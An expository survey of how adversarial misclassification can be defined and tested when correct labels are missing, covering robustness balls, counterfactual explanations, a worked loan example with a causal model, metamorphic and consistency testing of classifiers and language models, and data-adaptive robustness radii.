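# Defining adversarial misclassification without ground-truth labels

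## What counts as an error when the correct label is missing

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "panda" and "wombat". In machine learning, a training procedure produces the sorting rule by adjusting a general function, often a neural network, until its outputs agree with the labels that people have attached to a large set of examples. The trained function, f, returns an output f(x) for any input x, including inputs quite unlike the training examples. An adversarial example is, roughly, an input that somebody has designed to make such a function go wrong, usually by altering an ordinary input so slightly that a person sees no difference. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace much of the interest in the subject to pairs of images that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in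 2014. People could not tell the images in each pair apart, but image classifiers gave them different labels.

An error is a departure from a correct answer, but an input that an attacker has just made may have no correct answer on record. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the Szegedy paper, reports in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no standard definition of it. He prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. The change to the input need not be small, and the attacker need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Goodfellow defines a mistake as a deviation from "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labellers may be the best approximation to that standard in object recognition, but their perception does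 not define it.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines correctness with a second function alongside the classifier f, written here as c. The value c(x) is the ground-truth label of x, whether or not anyone knows it, and is 0 for nonsense inputs, such as pure noise that shows neither a panda nor a wombat. An altered input x' is an adversarial example to x when it lies within a small distance of x, c puts both in the same class (other than the nonsense class), and f classifies x correctly but x' incorrectly. *SoK* (2024), a paper on what attackers know about the models they attack, also assumes a ground-truth function, which can take a special value, ⊥. It does not require closeness, and it calls an adversarial example "grounded" only if the attacker built it from a harmless input.

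All of this is perfectly clear so long as c is available. The question is what to do when it is not.

### Three things to compare the prediction with

Diochnos and colleagues noticed that papers which appear to share a definition compare the prediction f(x') with one of three different things.

- **Error region:** f(x') ≠ c(x'). The model's answer on the altered input differs from the correct answer for the altered input.
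- **Prediction change:** f(x') ≠ f(x). The model's answer on the altered input differs from its own answer on the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x') ≠ c(x). The model's answer on the altered input differs from the correct answer for the original. The name comes from the thought that x' is a damaged copy of x, and that the model's job is to recover the label of the undamaged one.

Only the error-region comparison guarantees by itself that the model is wrong about x'. It is also the only one that needs a label at x', and Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) say in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that one typically cannot measure it for that reason. The corrupted-instance comparison needs only a label for the original input. Prediction change needs no label and can be checked by running the model on both inputs.

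Two assumptions connect the three definitions. *Truth proximity* means that the altered input has the same correct label as the original, c(x') = c(x). *Initial correctness* means that the model classified the original correctly, f(x) = c(x). Given truth proximity, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, because both compare f(x') with the same label. Given initial correctness, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, because f(x) and c(x) are the same label. Given both, all three coincide, which is presumably why so many papers never say which one they mean. Both assumptions are reasonable for photographs that look identical to people and a model that does well on the originals, but Diochnos and colleagues insist that neither holds in general.

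In their extreme case, f is perfect and agrees with c on every input. No attacker can then push any x into an error, so f has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But a perfect classifier still has a boundary between pandas and wombats. Inputs just beside that boundary have neighbours that correctly get a different label, and both of the other comparisons count those inputs as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues point to the opposite failure, in which a network that gives the same incorrect answer to every input passes the prediction-change test perfectly because its prediction never changes.

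A toy problem from Diochnos and colleagues shows how much measured robustness can differ between these extremes. Inputs are random strings of bits, and c and f each output "yes" exactly when all the bits on their list are 1. The list for c has two bits, and the list for f has the same two plus eighteen superfluous ones. Changing f's output on a typical string requires switching on every listed bit that is 0, which takes about ten flips on average. Making f wrong takes about one flip on average and never more than three, because switching on c's two bits makes the correct answer "yes", while f still outputs "no" if any of its eighteen extra bits is 0. The corrupted-instance figure is nearly eight flips. Measuring robustness by prediction change would therefore make this f seem ten times harder to fool than it is.

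### An error that needs no label to detect

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region comparison should be the definition and that the other two are at best ways of estimating it. This advice is hard to follow without labels at x', but a weaker claim about error can be made without any labels.

Suppose two inputs x and x' have the same correct label, c(x) = c(x'), but the classifier f predicts different labels for them, f(x) ≠ f(x'). Then f is wrong on at least one of them, because if it were right on both, f(x) = c(x) = c(x') = f(x').

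The argument assumes that the two inputs have the same correct label, but it doesn't depend on what that label is. Suppose a model labels one scan of a lung "malignant" and another, taken a second later, "benign". A technician who doesn't know the diagnosis and isn't qualified to make one can still conclude that the model made a mistake, but can't tell which scan it got wrong. If there are only two classes, exactly one of the predictions is wrong; if there are more, both may be.

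The assumption that the model is initially correct, f(x) = c(x), is needed only to locate the error. It gives f(x') ≠ f(x) = c(x) = c(x'), so the error is at x'. An attacker or a defender usually cares about this, since the altered input is the one that does the damage. Someone who only wants to know whether the model is defective in this neighbourhood does not need the assumption. An *unjustified change* is a prediction change with no corresponding change in the correct answer. In every unjustified change, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, because they differ while the correct answer stays the same.

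The result has two limits. First, it doesn't show that matching predictions are correct, since a network may always give the same incorrect answer. Second, it assumes c(x) = c(x'), meaning that both inputs have the same correct label, even if that label is unknown. This assumption needs a justification and can be false, as when a few strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a 9. Definitions that don't use ground-truth labels differ mainly in how they justify it.

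### Why the label is missing, and how much of it

The most obvious reason a correct label is missing is cost. Labelling means paying people, often experts, and there are many inputs near a given x. A string of only 100 bits has 166,750 neighbours within three flips, and an image has far more. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that experts may disagree, in which case paying more would not produce an agreed label. Diochnos and colleagues mention work on images so confusing that the people asked to label them could reasonably answer "I do not know".

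Some inputs may have no correct label. Freiesleben gives examples from a lending model that takes the applicant's number of pets as an input. A form with a negative number of pets is meaningless. One with five million pets is intelligible but describes nobody. A person with four pets and an income of €29,000 a year is realistic but may be absent from the training data. The model returns a decision for all three, but we can sensibly ask whether the decision is correct only for the last.

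Studying the data more closely cannot always supply the missing label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives an example in which all the data lie along a straight line in a high-dimensional space, with positive examples on one side of the origin and negative ones on the other. A classifier whose boundary is tilted relative to the true one can label every point on the line correctly and still have an adversarial example for each of them, because a step off the line can cross the classifier's boundary before it crosses the true one. More data from the line would not help, because those data do not determine the correct labels off it. The textbook instead looks outside the data and interprets the ground truth c as how a human would classify the altered input.

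Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, question whether a correct label always exists. The truth of a prediction such as "this digit is a 6" does not depend on the model. But when a bank uses a model to grant loans, they argue, the output settles the matter, and "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". This seems too strong as a general claim about loans. Whether an applicant would repay is a fact that the bank's decision does not create, though the bank will never observe it for people it turns away. The objection does show that we have to specify which question the label answers, because whether someone would repay has a ground truth, while whether they should get a loan may not.

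The phrase "without labels" covers situations that differ in severity. In the mildest, only x' lacks a label. Researchers with a benchmark are usually in this position. They take c(x) from the test set and carry it over to x' by truth proximity, as do Wang and colleagues, who adopt the corrupted-instance comparison. A bank that examines its model on this morning's applicants has no label for either x or x', but it can draw on years of labelled records. An outside auditor who can only query the model is in the worst position, with no labels at all, not even from training data. A definition that works for the bank may be useless to the auditor. Both can use the "at least one is wrong" result if they can defend the premise that the correct label has not changed.

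### Explanations and attacks from one formula

It was a problem about explanation that made the missing label a matter of definition. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a way to account for an automated decision to the person on the receiving end. Their proposal is to report a small change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome: with €5,000 more salary and one outstanding loan fewer, to use an example of Freiesleben's, the bank would have accepted the application. Such a statement is a *counterfactual explanation*. To find one, a computer searches for the x' that minimises

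d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), y*)

where y* is the desired output, d measures how far x' is from x, d' measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between the two. Wachter and colleagues use a squared difference for the second term and raise λ until the output is close enough to y*. The same formula, applied to an image classifier, produces adversarial examples. They saw this at once. DeepFool, a well-known attack algorithm, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification, and this, they write, is "a counterfactual by a different name".

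Wachter and colleagues did think that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in practice, for two reasons. The first is the choice of distance measure. Attacks on images tend to make tiny changes to very many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes few features. They therefore suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results, which favours changes to only a few features. The second is that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

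Browne and Swift accept that the two cases are mathematically equivalent but reject both grounds for separating them. Changing a single pixel is as sparse as a change can be and often makes an image classifier go wrong, yet nobody finds the result explanatory. Adversarial images also pass the possible-worlds test, because they still work after someone prints them and photographs the print with a cheap camera. Browne and Swift instead separate the cases by whether the inputs mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income and grade-point average do and the redness of one pixel does not.

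Freiesleben replies with the perfect classifier again, a model that gives every digit its correct label. Given a handwritten 3, the formula for the nearest input with a different label might return a 9 that looks rather like the 3. This 9 is a sound counterfactual and tells us something about how the model separates the two digits, but it is not an adversarial example, because the model labels it correctly. Since this model has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two cannot be the same. Freiesleben accordingly defines a counterfactual to x as an input with a different output that lies as close to x as possible, whether or not the model classifies it correctly. He defines an adversarial as an input with a different output that lies within some distance ε of x *and* that the model misclassifies. Misclassification is the main difference; a minor one is that an adversarial need only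 be close to x, not the closest.

Freiesleben argues against the appeal to meaning by pointing out that researchers now build attacks on tables of meaningful features and offer explanations of image classifiers. He also explains why the same formula would yield attacks for images and explanations for tabular data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest input that a model classifies differently is very probably unlike its training data, where its predictions are unreliable. He says misclassification in image attacks happens more or less by accident, and no term in the formula requires it. With a few tabular features, a model tends to extrapolate better, so these accidental misclassifications are rarer.

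The two sides disagree because they use different comparisons from the list above. If an adversarial example is a small input change that changes the prediction, as it is for DeepFool, then Wachter and colleagues and Browne and Swift are correct that it is a counterfactual. If it is an input on which the model errs, the case of the perfect classifier shows that Freiesleben is right. There is good reason to prefer his usage, since it would be odd to say that someone had attacked a model by showing it a 9 and getting the answer "9". But his definition requires a ground truth at x', so an input without one cannot be adversarial. Freiesleben concedes that these labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests that a causal model of the features might take their place.

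### A loan application and its causal model

Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who fills in an online form with her salary, savings, number of pets and so on. The model assessing her application has learned from past data that people with more pets repay more often, and she gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The example below is a simplified variant, small enough to compute by hand, which makes the vocabulary of causal modelling easier to learn. All sums of money are in units of €10,000.

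There are three features, income I, savings S and pets P, and the fact that the bank cares about is R, whether the applicant would repay. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the arrows run from income to savings, from income to repayment and from savings to repayment. No arrow enters or leaves pets. A *structural causal model* (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a background term, U, that stands for everything the model leaves out:

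I = U_I

S = 0.5 × I + U_S

P = U_P

R = "repays" if I + S ≥ 6, otherwise "defaults"

The last line needs no background term because the example stipulates that income and savings completely determine repayment. That stipulation also determines the correct decision c, which is to approve if I + S ≥ 6 and to reject otherwise. The bank doesn't have this rule, only a trained model f that approves if I + S + 0.5P ≥ 6 and so counts each pet as €5,000.

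An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so its own equation no longer applies, while the other equations still hold. The notation do(I = 3.9) means that something outside the model fixes income at 3.9. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a structural equation by definition stays valid under every allowed intervention, and whoever specifies a causal model has to determine which interventions are allowed. The effects of an intervention follow the direction of the arrows. Raising someone's income raises her savings, but a gift into her savings account, do(S = 2.4), doesn't change her income.

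In a causal model, a *counterfactual* is the value a variable would have had for the same individual under an intervention, with the background terms held fixed. For example, we can ask what savings an applicant with income I = 3.6, savings S = 2.0 and P = 0 would have had if her income were 3.9. Her savings equation gives 2.0 = 0.5 × 3.6 + U_S, so her background term U_S is 0.2, meaning she saves slightly more than expected from her income alone. With the same background term and an income of 3.9, her savings would have been 0.5 × 3.9 + 0.2 = 2.15.

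This applicant's income and savings add up to 5.6, and the model's score for her is also 5.6. The model rejects her and she would default, so initial correctness holds. Each of the following changes gets her approved.

| | Income I | Savings S | Pets P | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.6 | reject |
| A: she declares one pet | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1 | 6.1 | approve |
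| B: her income really rises, and her savings follow | 3.9 | 2.15 | 0 | 6.05 | approve |
| C: she enters a higher income, savings unchanged | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | approve |

Change B is the counterfactual just computed, the result of do(I = 3.9). Change C is what a counterfactual explanation would report if the search could alter only income, but no intervention on income alone would produce it, because with an income of 4.0 her savings would have been 2.2. Wachter and colleagues' formula for such explanations includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", and they say their method does not rely on knowledge of causal structure, though they allow several features to be varied together to keep the alternative realistic. The advice to this applicant therefore depends on which sense of "counterfactual" is used. She needs an income of €40,000 if her savings are held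 at 2.0, but only about €38,700 if they change with her income.

Change C also shows that "the correct label" for an altered input is ambiguous. It could mean the label the repayment rule gives for the numbers on the form, or the label it gives for the finances of the woman who filled it in. The form matches her finances for B but not for C.

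## Counting every change among inputs assumed to share a label

The simplest way to define adversarial misclassification without knowing the correct label is to decide in advance which inputs must share a label. An evaluator chooses a perturbation set U(x) for an input x, assumes the correct label is the same throughout the set, and counts every change in prediction within it as an error. If the assumption holds, every such change is unjustified, because at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

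One advantage of this position is that it needs no labels, so even the outside auditor can use it. Two auditors who start from the same set will agree on whether a pair of predictions counts as an error, whereas they might disagree if they had to judge each altered input by eye. The condition also involves only the function f and a set of inputs, so it can be stated mathematically, and a computer can sometimes prove that it holds for infinitely many inputs at once, which is more than anyone could label.

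### The ball and its certificate

The usual perturbation set is a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance ε of x. A model is *locally robust* at x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x' − x‖ is the length of the change. For images, researchers often take the length to be the largest change to any single pixel. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lets each pixel of a small colour photograph move by up to 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see, and each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.3, which is easy to see. The value of ε is a choice, and the definition gives no advice on how to make it.

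An attack searches the ball for a single x' with a different prediction. If it finds none, the model may still not be robust, because no search can try every input. A verifier instead calculates a bound on how far the model's output can move anywhere in the ball. If that much movement can't carry the output across the decision boundary, the verifier certifies that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. If the bound is loose, the verifier can fail to certify a robust network.

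The lending model's local robustness can be checked by hand. The model approves applicants whose score, I + S + 0.5P, is at least 6. With straight-line distance, a change of length ε can raise the score by at most 1.5ε, since √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5. The applicant starts at 5.6, so for ε = 0.25 her score can reach at most 5.975. The model therefore rejects every input within that distance of hers and is locally robust there.

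This proves only that the prediction stays the same. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, point out that such a certificate does not guarantee a correct prediction at either the original input or the altered one. A certificate becomes much more valuable if the correct answer is also constant on the ball, because one label at x then shows whether f is right everywhere in the ball or wrong everywhere in it.

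Balcan and colleagues describe how to certify correctness as well as stability. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known family of rules, such as all straight-line boundaries, and discard every rule in the family that gets a labelled training example wrong. The correct rule remains, so wherever all the remaining rules agree, they are correct. If they all give the same answer throughout a ball, a model that also gives that answer throughout the ball is both stable and correct there. The guarantee requires labelled data and fails if the assumption about the family is false.

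The loan application shows what happens when the correct answer varies within the ball. The table shows the result of applying a ball with ε = 0.5 to the three changes that got the applicant approved.

| | Length of the change | Counted as an error? | Correct answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she declares one pet | 1 | no, outside the ball | still reject |
| B: her income really rises, and her savings follow | 0.34 | yes | approve |
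| C: she enters a higher income, savings unchanged | 0.4 | yes | approve for the form, reject for her real finances |

The definition gets both A and B wrong. It doesn't count A as an error, although the pet is the only feature the model handles incorrectly, and it counts B as an error, although the applicant's finances really improved. It also treats C the same as B, although C is an exaggeration and B is true.

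Part of the problem is that the ball is too large. The correct rule approves when I + S reaches 6, and the shortest change to income and savings that raises the sum from 5.6 to 6 has length 0.28. Truth proximity therefore fails inside a ball of radius 0.5, and a bank that used the correct rule would also fail the test. Pets come in whole numbers, so every possible form within 0.5 of this one has no pets, and the model and the correct rule agree on all forms without pets. Every change that the definition counts here is therefore a false alarm, judged by the numbers on the form.

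A larger ball would include the pet change, but also many more real improvements. Changing the scale works better. In the distance used so far, one pet counts as much as €10,000. If it counted as much as €2,000 and ε were 0.25, the ball would contain A but not B or C, and every possible form in it would have the same correct answer. But someone would choose that scale only if they already knew that pets are irrelevant to repayment.

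Another remedy is to restrict the perturbation set to altered inputs whose correct label is the same as the original's, as Balcan and colleagues do in one of their definitions. But this requires the correct labels, which the perturbation set was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Transformations instead of distances

A ball also leaves out many changes that plainly don't matter. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees or dimming its light alters nearly every pixel, which puts the result far from the original by any pixel-based measure, and sentences have no obvious distance measure. A natural alternative is to list transformations that supposedly preserve the label, such as rotation, a change of lighting or a paraphrase, and define the perturbation set as whatever they produce from x. Certification can also use such sets, and Robey's thesis includes a chapter on certifying networks against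 real-world shifts in their inputs.

Rotation does not always preserve the label. Whether it does depends on the input's class and the angle. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, but the same rotation doesn't change the label of a 0 or an 8, and a ten-degree rotation doesn't change the label of any digit.

If the validity of a rotation depends on the class, a tester can't tell whether a half-turn is allowed for an unlabelled digit. The tester can either keep to a range of rotations that is safe for every class or find a condition that can be checked without knowing the label. In chess, for example, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change who should win, provided that there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and that neither king can still castle. A tester can check both conditions without knowing who is winning.

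In language too, whether a change preserves the label depends on the task, and more changes preserve it when the labels are coarse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, suggest that a program which sorts sentences into positive, neutral and negative should give the same answer for "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". That seems right for three classes, but it would be wrong for a program that scores sentiment on a scale. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, warn that replacing "great" with "superb" may correctly raise such a score.

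### Relations that a correct program must satisfy

Software testers faced this problem long before anyone attacked a neural network. A *test oracle* is a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. The tester can also split the reported route at an intermediate stop and check that the shortest distances for the two parts add up to the distance for the whole. Chen and colleagues apply both checks to a program with a deliberate mistake, and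 the checks reveal it. In a network of one-way streets, only the second check is valid.

*Metamorphic testing* is the name for this method, and a *metamorphic relation* is a property connecting several inputs and their outputs that any correct program must have. Because the relation is a necessary condition of correctness, as Zheng and colleagues put it, a violation shows a fault even when nobody can tell whether any single output is right. Cho and colleagues write the relation as an implication:

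R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, their outputs should satisfy the relation R_out. Local robustness is the special case with two inputs, where R_in means "at most ε apart" and R_out means "equal".

The lending model violates a relation of this kind when R_in is "the two forms give the same income and savings" and R_out is "the two decisions are the same". Change A, the extra pet, breaks the relation. Changes B and C alter the income, so the relation does not apply to them. The ball should have produced this same result. The test needs no repayment records, but the tester must already know that pets are irrelevant, because the method does not supply that knowledge.

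*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software under the name CheckList. In its *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that preserves the label and expects the prediction to stay the same. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect the sentiment a program assigns to it. Across three commercial services and two research models, all from around 2019, between 6% and 21% of such swaps changed the prediction. In the *directional expectation test*, the tester expects the label to move in a known direction, or not to move in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but Google's service raised its score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases after additions like this one. Both tests run on unlabelled text. In a user study, the team responsible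 for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to find new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively.

Directional tests can sometimes catch a classifier that gives every input the same label. Such a classifier passes every invariance test. It also passes the "You are lame." test, which only forbids a change in one direction. But Ribeiro and colleagues also test programs that decide whether two questions are duplicates. They take a pair of questions about the population of England and replace "England" with "Turkey" in one of them. The two questions can no longer be duplicates, so a program that always answers "duplicate" fails.

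### Consistency without a shared label

When relations can require a difference as well as a match, the inputs no longer need to have the same label. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such relations to test models whose answers nobody can check, either because the model is better than any human or because the facts lie in the future. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team that goes out in the group stage can't win the cup.

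Their rule has the form "if the inputs satisfy P, then the correct answers satisfy Q". For two inputs with the same label, Q means "equal", and a model that gives them different answers is wrong on at least one. The same argument works for any other Q. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong, because the correct answers would satisfy Q.

Fluri and colleagues applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They generated 200,000 random positions with no pawns and no castling, applied seven rotations and reflections to each board, and recorded the largest difference between its ratings. All versions of a board have the same true value, so if two ratings differ by d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more. The difference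 exceeded 0.05 on 20.2% of the boards and 0.5 on 0.09% of them, or about 180 boards. Serious inconsistencies were rare, as one would expect of such a strong player, but searching with an evolutionary algorithm instead of sampling at random found up to nine times more of them.

A chess position has a true value even if nobody knows it. Whether a judge should grant bail is more contestable, but it still seems safe to assume that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions in which the criminal record was better or worse and everything else stayed the same. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the suspect with his original record and granted it when his record was worse. We can tell that something went wrong in these cases without a theory of when bail is deserved.

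Consistent answers prove much less. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against the rules of probability. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to one, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and probabilities that depend on each other must obey Bayes' rule. GPT-4 strongly violated these requirements in 10.9%, 12.5% and 58.8% of cases respectively. But a forecaster who answers "50%" to every question would pass all three checks, and his forecasts would be worthless. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applied the first check to more recent language models and explicitly warns against using the results to rank them by factual performance. When a Qwen model could see the relevant evidence, 215 of its 288 pairs of answers added up to exactly one, but that figure doesn't show how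 many of the answers were true.

Even consistency is hard to establish, because it means showing that there are no violations anywhere. Fluri and colleagues note that verifying a network's invariance to adversarial examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### False alarms in tests of language models

This assumes that the relation holds between the correct answers. Testing language models requires people or programs to rewrite sentences on a large scale, and researchers can measure how often the assumption fails. Cho and colleagues did so in the study already mentioned. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, and implemented 36 of them, including paraphrases, typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant extra sentences. They used these to test three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) on four tasks: answering questions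 about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. In 561,267 tests, the models violated the relation 18% of the time on average. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The researchers then examined a sample of 967 violations by hand (937, according to the paper's introduction). About 62% were real errors and the other 38% were false alarms. The sample had equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of false alarms among all the violations could be higher or lower. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The models in the study are now old, but the rate was similar for all three, and the false alarms come mostly from the tests.

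The most common cause was a transformation that did too much or too little. One program for adding typing errors turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably answer differently. Truth proximity fails here, as it did for the ball in the loan example.

Another cause does not arise in classification, where anyone can see whether the predicted class has changed. When the output is free text, somebody has to decide whether two different sentences give the same answer. Cho and colleagues left this to a program that measures similarity of meaning, which treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance, for instance, as different answers. Some questions also have several right answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II. Deciding whether a language model's prediction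 has changed therefore takes some judgement, although this was supposed to be the part of the definition that needs none.

These models also don't always give the same answer to the same input. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times, and only 28% of those tests failed on all ten runs. If f(x) can change from one run to the next, a difference between f(x) and f(x') is poor evidence that the change in input caused it, so a tester has to repeat the comparison before counting it.

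The original inputs were labelled, so the study also shows how many wrong answers the method misses. In roughly 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held; in roughly 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The method therefore missed about three in four wrong answers, although some answers counted as wrong were probably acceptable alternatives to the recorded one. In about 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Where these failures reflected real errors, the labelled data could not have revealed them, because the errors were on altered inputs that nobody had labelled.

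Cho and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the vagueness of language. The mathematical relation x² = (−x)² cannot produce any, but "replace a word with its synonym" is more of a guideline, and a program can apply it badly. One response is to use stricter rewrites. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logical questions and rephrased each in four ways, mostly by rules of logic, such as adding a double negation or turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". They checked the results by hand but report no rate of false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of cases. Putting the question in the passive voice had little effect on its success rate, while the "if not Q then not P" form lowered it to 72.4%.

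Gu and Chen call this second figure "consistency", but they compute it from labels, since all five answers have to be correct. When set to reason at length, the larger GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Under Gu and Chen's rules, that answer should stay the same when the question is negated. If a model gives it to all five versions of a question, its answers agree perfectly, and a check without labels would not detect the errors.

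## Judging a change from the training data

Unlike the outside auditor, the bank in the loan example has years of labelled records. They show roughly which applicants repay and which default, though they can't contain the correct answer for a form that somebody altered this morning. A definition can use these records in place of a label for the altered input x'. The ball is the obvious thing to improve. It failed in the loan example because its radius was larger than the distance to the nearest genuine change of label.

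### A radius for each applicant

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that no single radius suits every input and that the radius at each input should depend on the data. They use the *Bayes classifier*, b, as their standard. It gives each input the label most common among such inputs, so no classifier makes fewer errors across the population. Where there are no data, b gives the label of the nearest region that has data.

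The *margin rate* describes how much of the population lies close to the boundary of b. For a randomly chosen member x of the population,

Φ(r) = the probability that b(z) ≠ b(x) for some z with ‖z − x‖ < r

If Φ(0.2) = 0.02 in the loan example, then 2% of applicants are within €2,000 of finances that ought to get the opposite decision.

A bank can use the margin rate to bound how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the most robust classifier at a fixed radius r. Suppose it counts its model as wrong about an applicant whenever the model gives any point within r of her a label other than her correct one. The share of the population that the model gets wrong in this sense is its *robust loss*. The classifier with the lowest robust loss may not be the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest ordinary errors. Chowdhury and Urner's first theorem shows that if the margin rate Φ(r) is at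 most δ, the most robust classifier has an error rate at most δ above the Bayes classifier's, and the Bayes classifier has a robust loss at most δ above the lowest possible.

A wrong answer at x itself counts toward robust loss, so a classifier's robust loss is never below its error rate, and therefore never below the Bayes error rate. The Bayes classifier's robust loss exceeds its error rate by at most δ, because only applicants within r of its boundary can add to the difference, and they make up at most δ of the population. The lowest robust loss therefore lies between the Bayes error rate and that rate plus δ.

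If the features also fully determine the label, as they do in the loan example, the Bayes classifier makes no errors, and the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the population. Otherwise, they can disagree on half of it while their losses stay nearly equal. In Chowdhury and Urner's example, the labels are nearly random, so moving a classifier's boundary to a place where there are no data can change half of its answers while barely reducing its accuracy.

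Even when the labels are certain, a radius slightly outside the safe range can give a useless classifier the lowest possible robust loss. For example, a population might have two kinds of applicant in equal numbers, one that always repays and one that always defaults, separated by a distance D. Up to r = D/2, a classifier can be right throughout both balls. Above D/2 the balls overlap, so no classifier can be right throughout both, and one that rejects everybody has as low a robust loss as any other. Above D, each ball contains the other kind of applicant. Every classifier with the lowest robust loss then gives both kinds the same answer and is wrong about half the population, although the Bayes classifier makes no errors.

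A single safe radius can still be a poor compromise if the gap between the classes varies. If repaying and defaulting applicants are 0.2 apart in one part of the data and 1.1 apart in another, the radius can't exceed 0.1, half the smaller gap. It therefore allows a boundary only 0.1 from an applicant in the second part, where a radius of 0.55 would be safe.

Chowdhury and Urner accordingly ask a model to be as robust at each point as the Bayes classifier is there. Let B_g(x) be the largest ball around x in which a classifier g gives only one answer. The *adaptive robust loss* of a model f on an input x with label y is

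1 if f(x) ≠ y or B_b(x) ⊄ B_f(x), and 0 otherwise

A model can meet this requirement without giving the same answer on both sides of b's boundary, which the fixed ball sometimes demanded. If there are applicants with every combination of income and savings, then b is the repayment rule, and its ball around the applicant in the loan example has a radius of 0.28. The lending model's answer is constant only up to a radius of 0.27, so the model fails. The nearest form it gets wrong has slightly more income, slightly more savings and about a tenth of a pet. Nobody could submit such a form, but the model is still correctly judged to fail, because its error here comes from counting pets.

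Unfortunately the bank can't compute this loss, because it doesn't know b. Chowdhury and Urner's substitute uses the labelled records. For a record xᵢ with label yᵢ, let ρ(xᵢ) be the distance to the nearest record with a different label. The *empirical adaptive robust loss* is the share of records for which

f(z) ≠ yᵢ for some z with ‖z − xᵢ‖ < k · ρ(xᵢ)

where k is a constant (c in their notation). If k is at most 1/2, the requirements can't contradict each other. Take two records with different labels at distance D. Each has a differently labelled record no further away than D, so neither radius exceeds D/2 and the balls don't overlap. With a larger k, an input might fall into both balls and would then need both labels.

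Suppose the applicant is on file as a defaulter, and the nearest applicant who repaid has an income of 3.8, savings of 2.3 and no pets. The distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36, so with k = 1/2 her radius is 0.18. The extra pet (A) is 1 away from her original form, the real rise in income (B) is 0.34 away and the exaggerated income (C) is 0.4 away. All three lie outside the radius, so the definition doesn't apply to them. This avoids the false alarms about B and C, but it also leaves the extra pet undetected.

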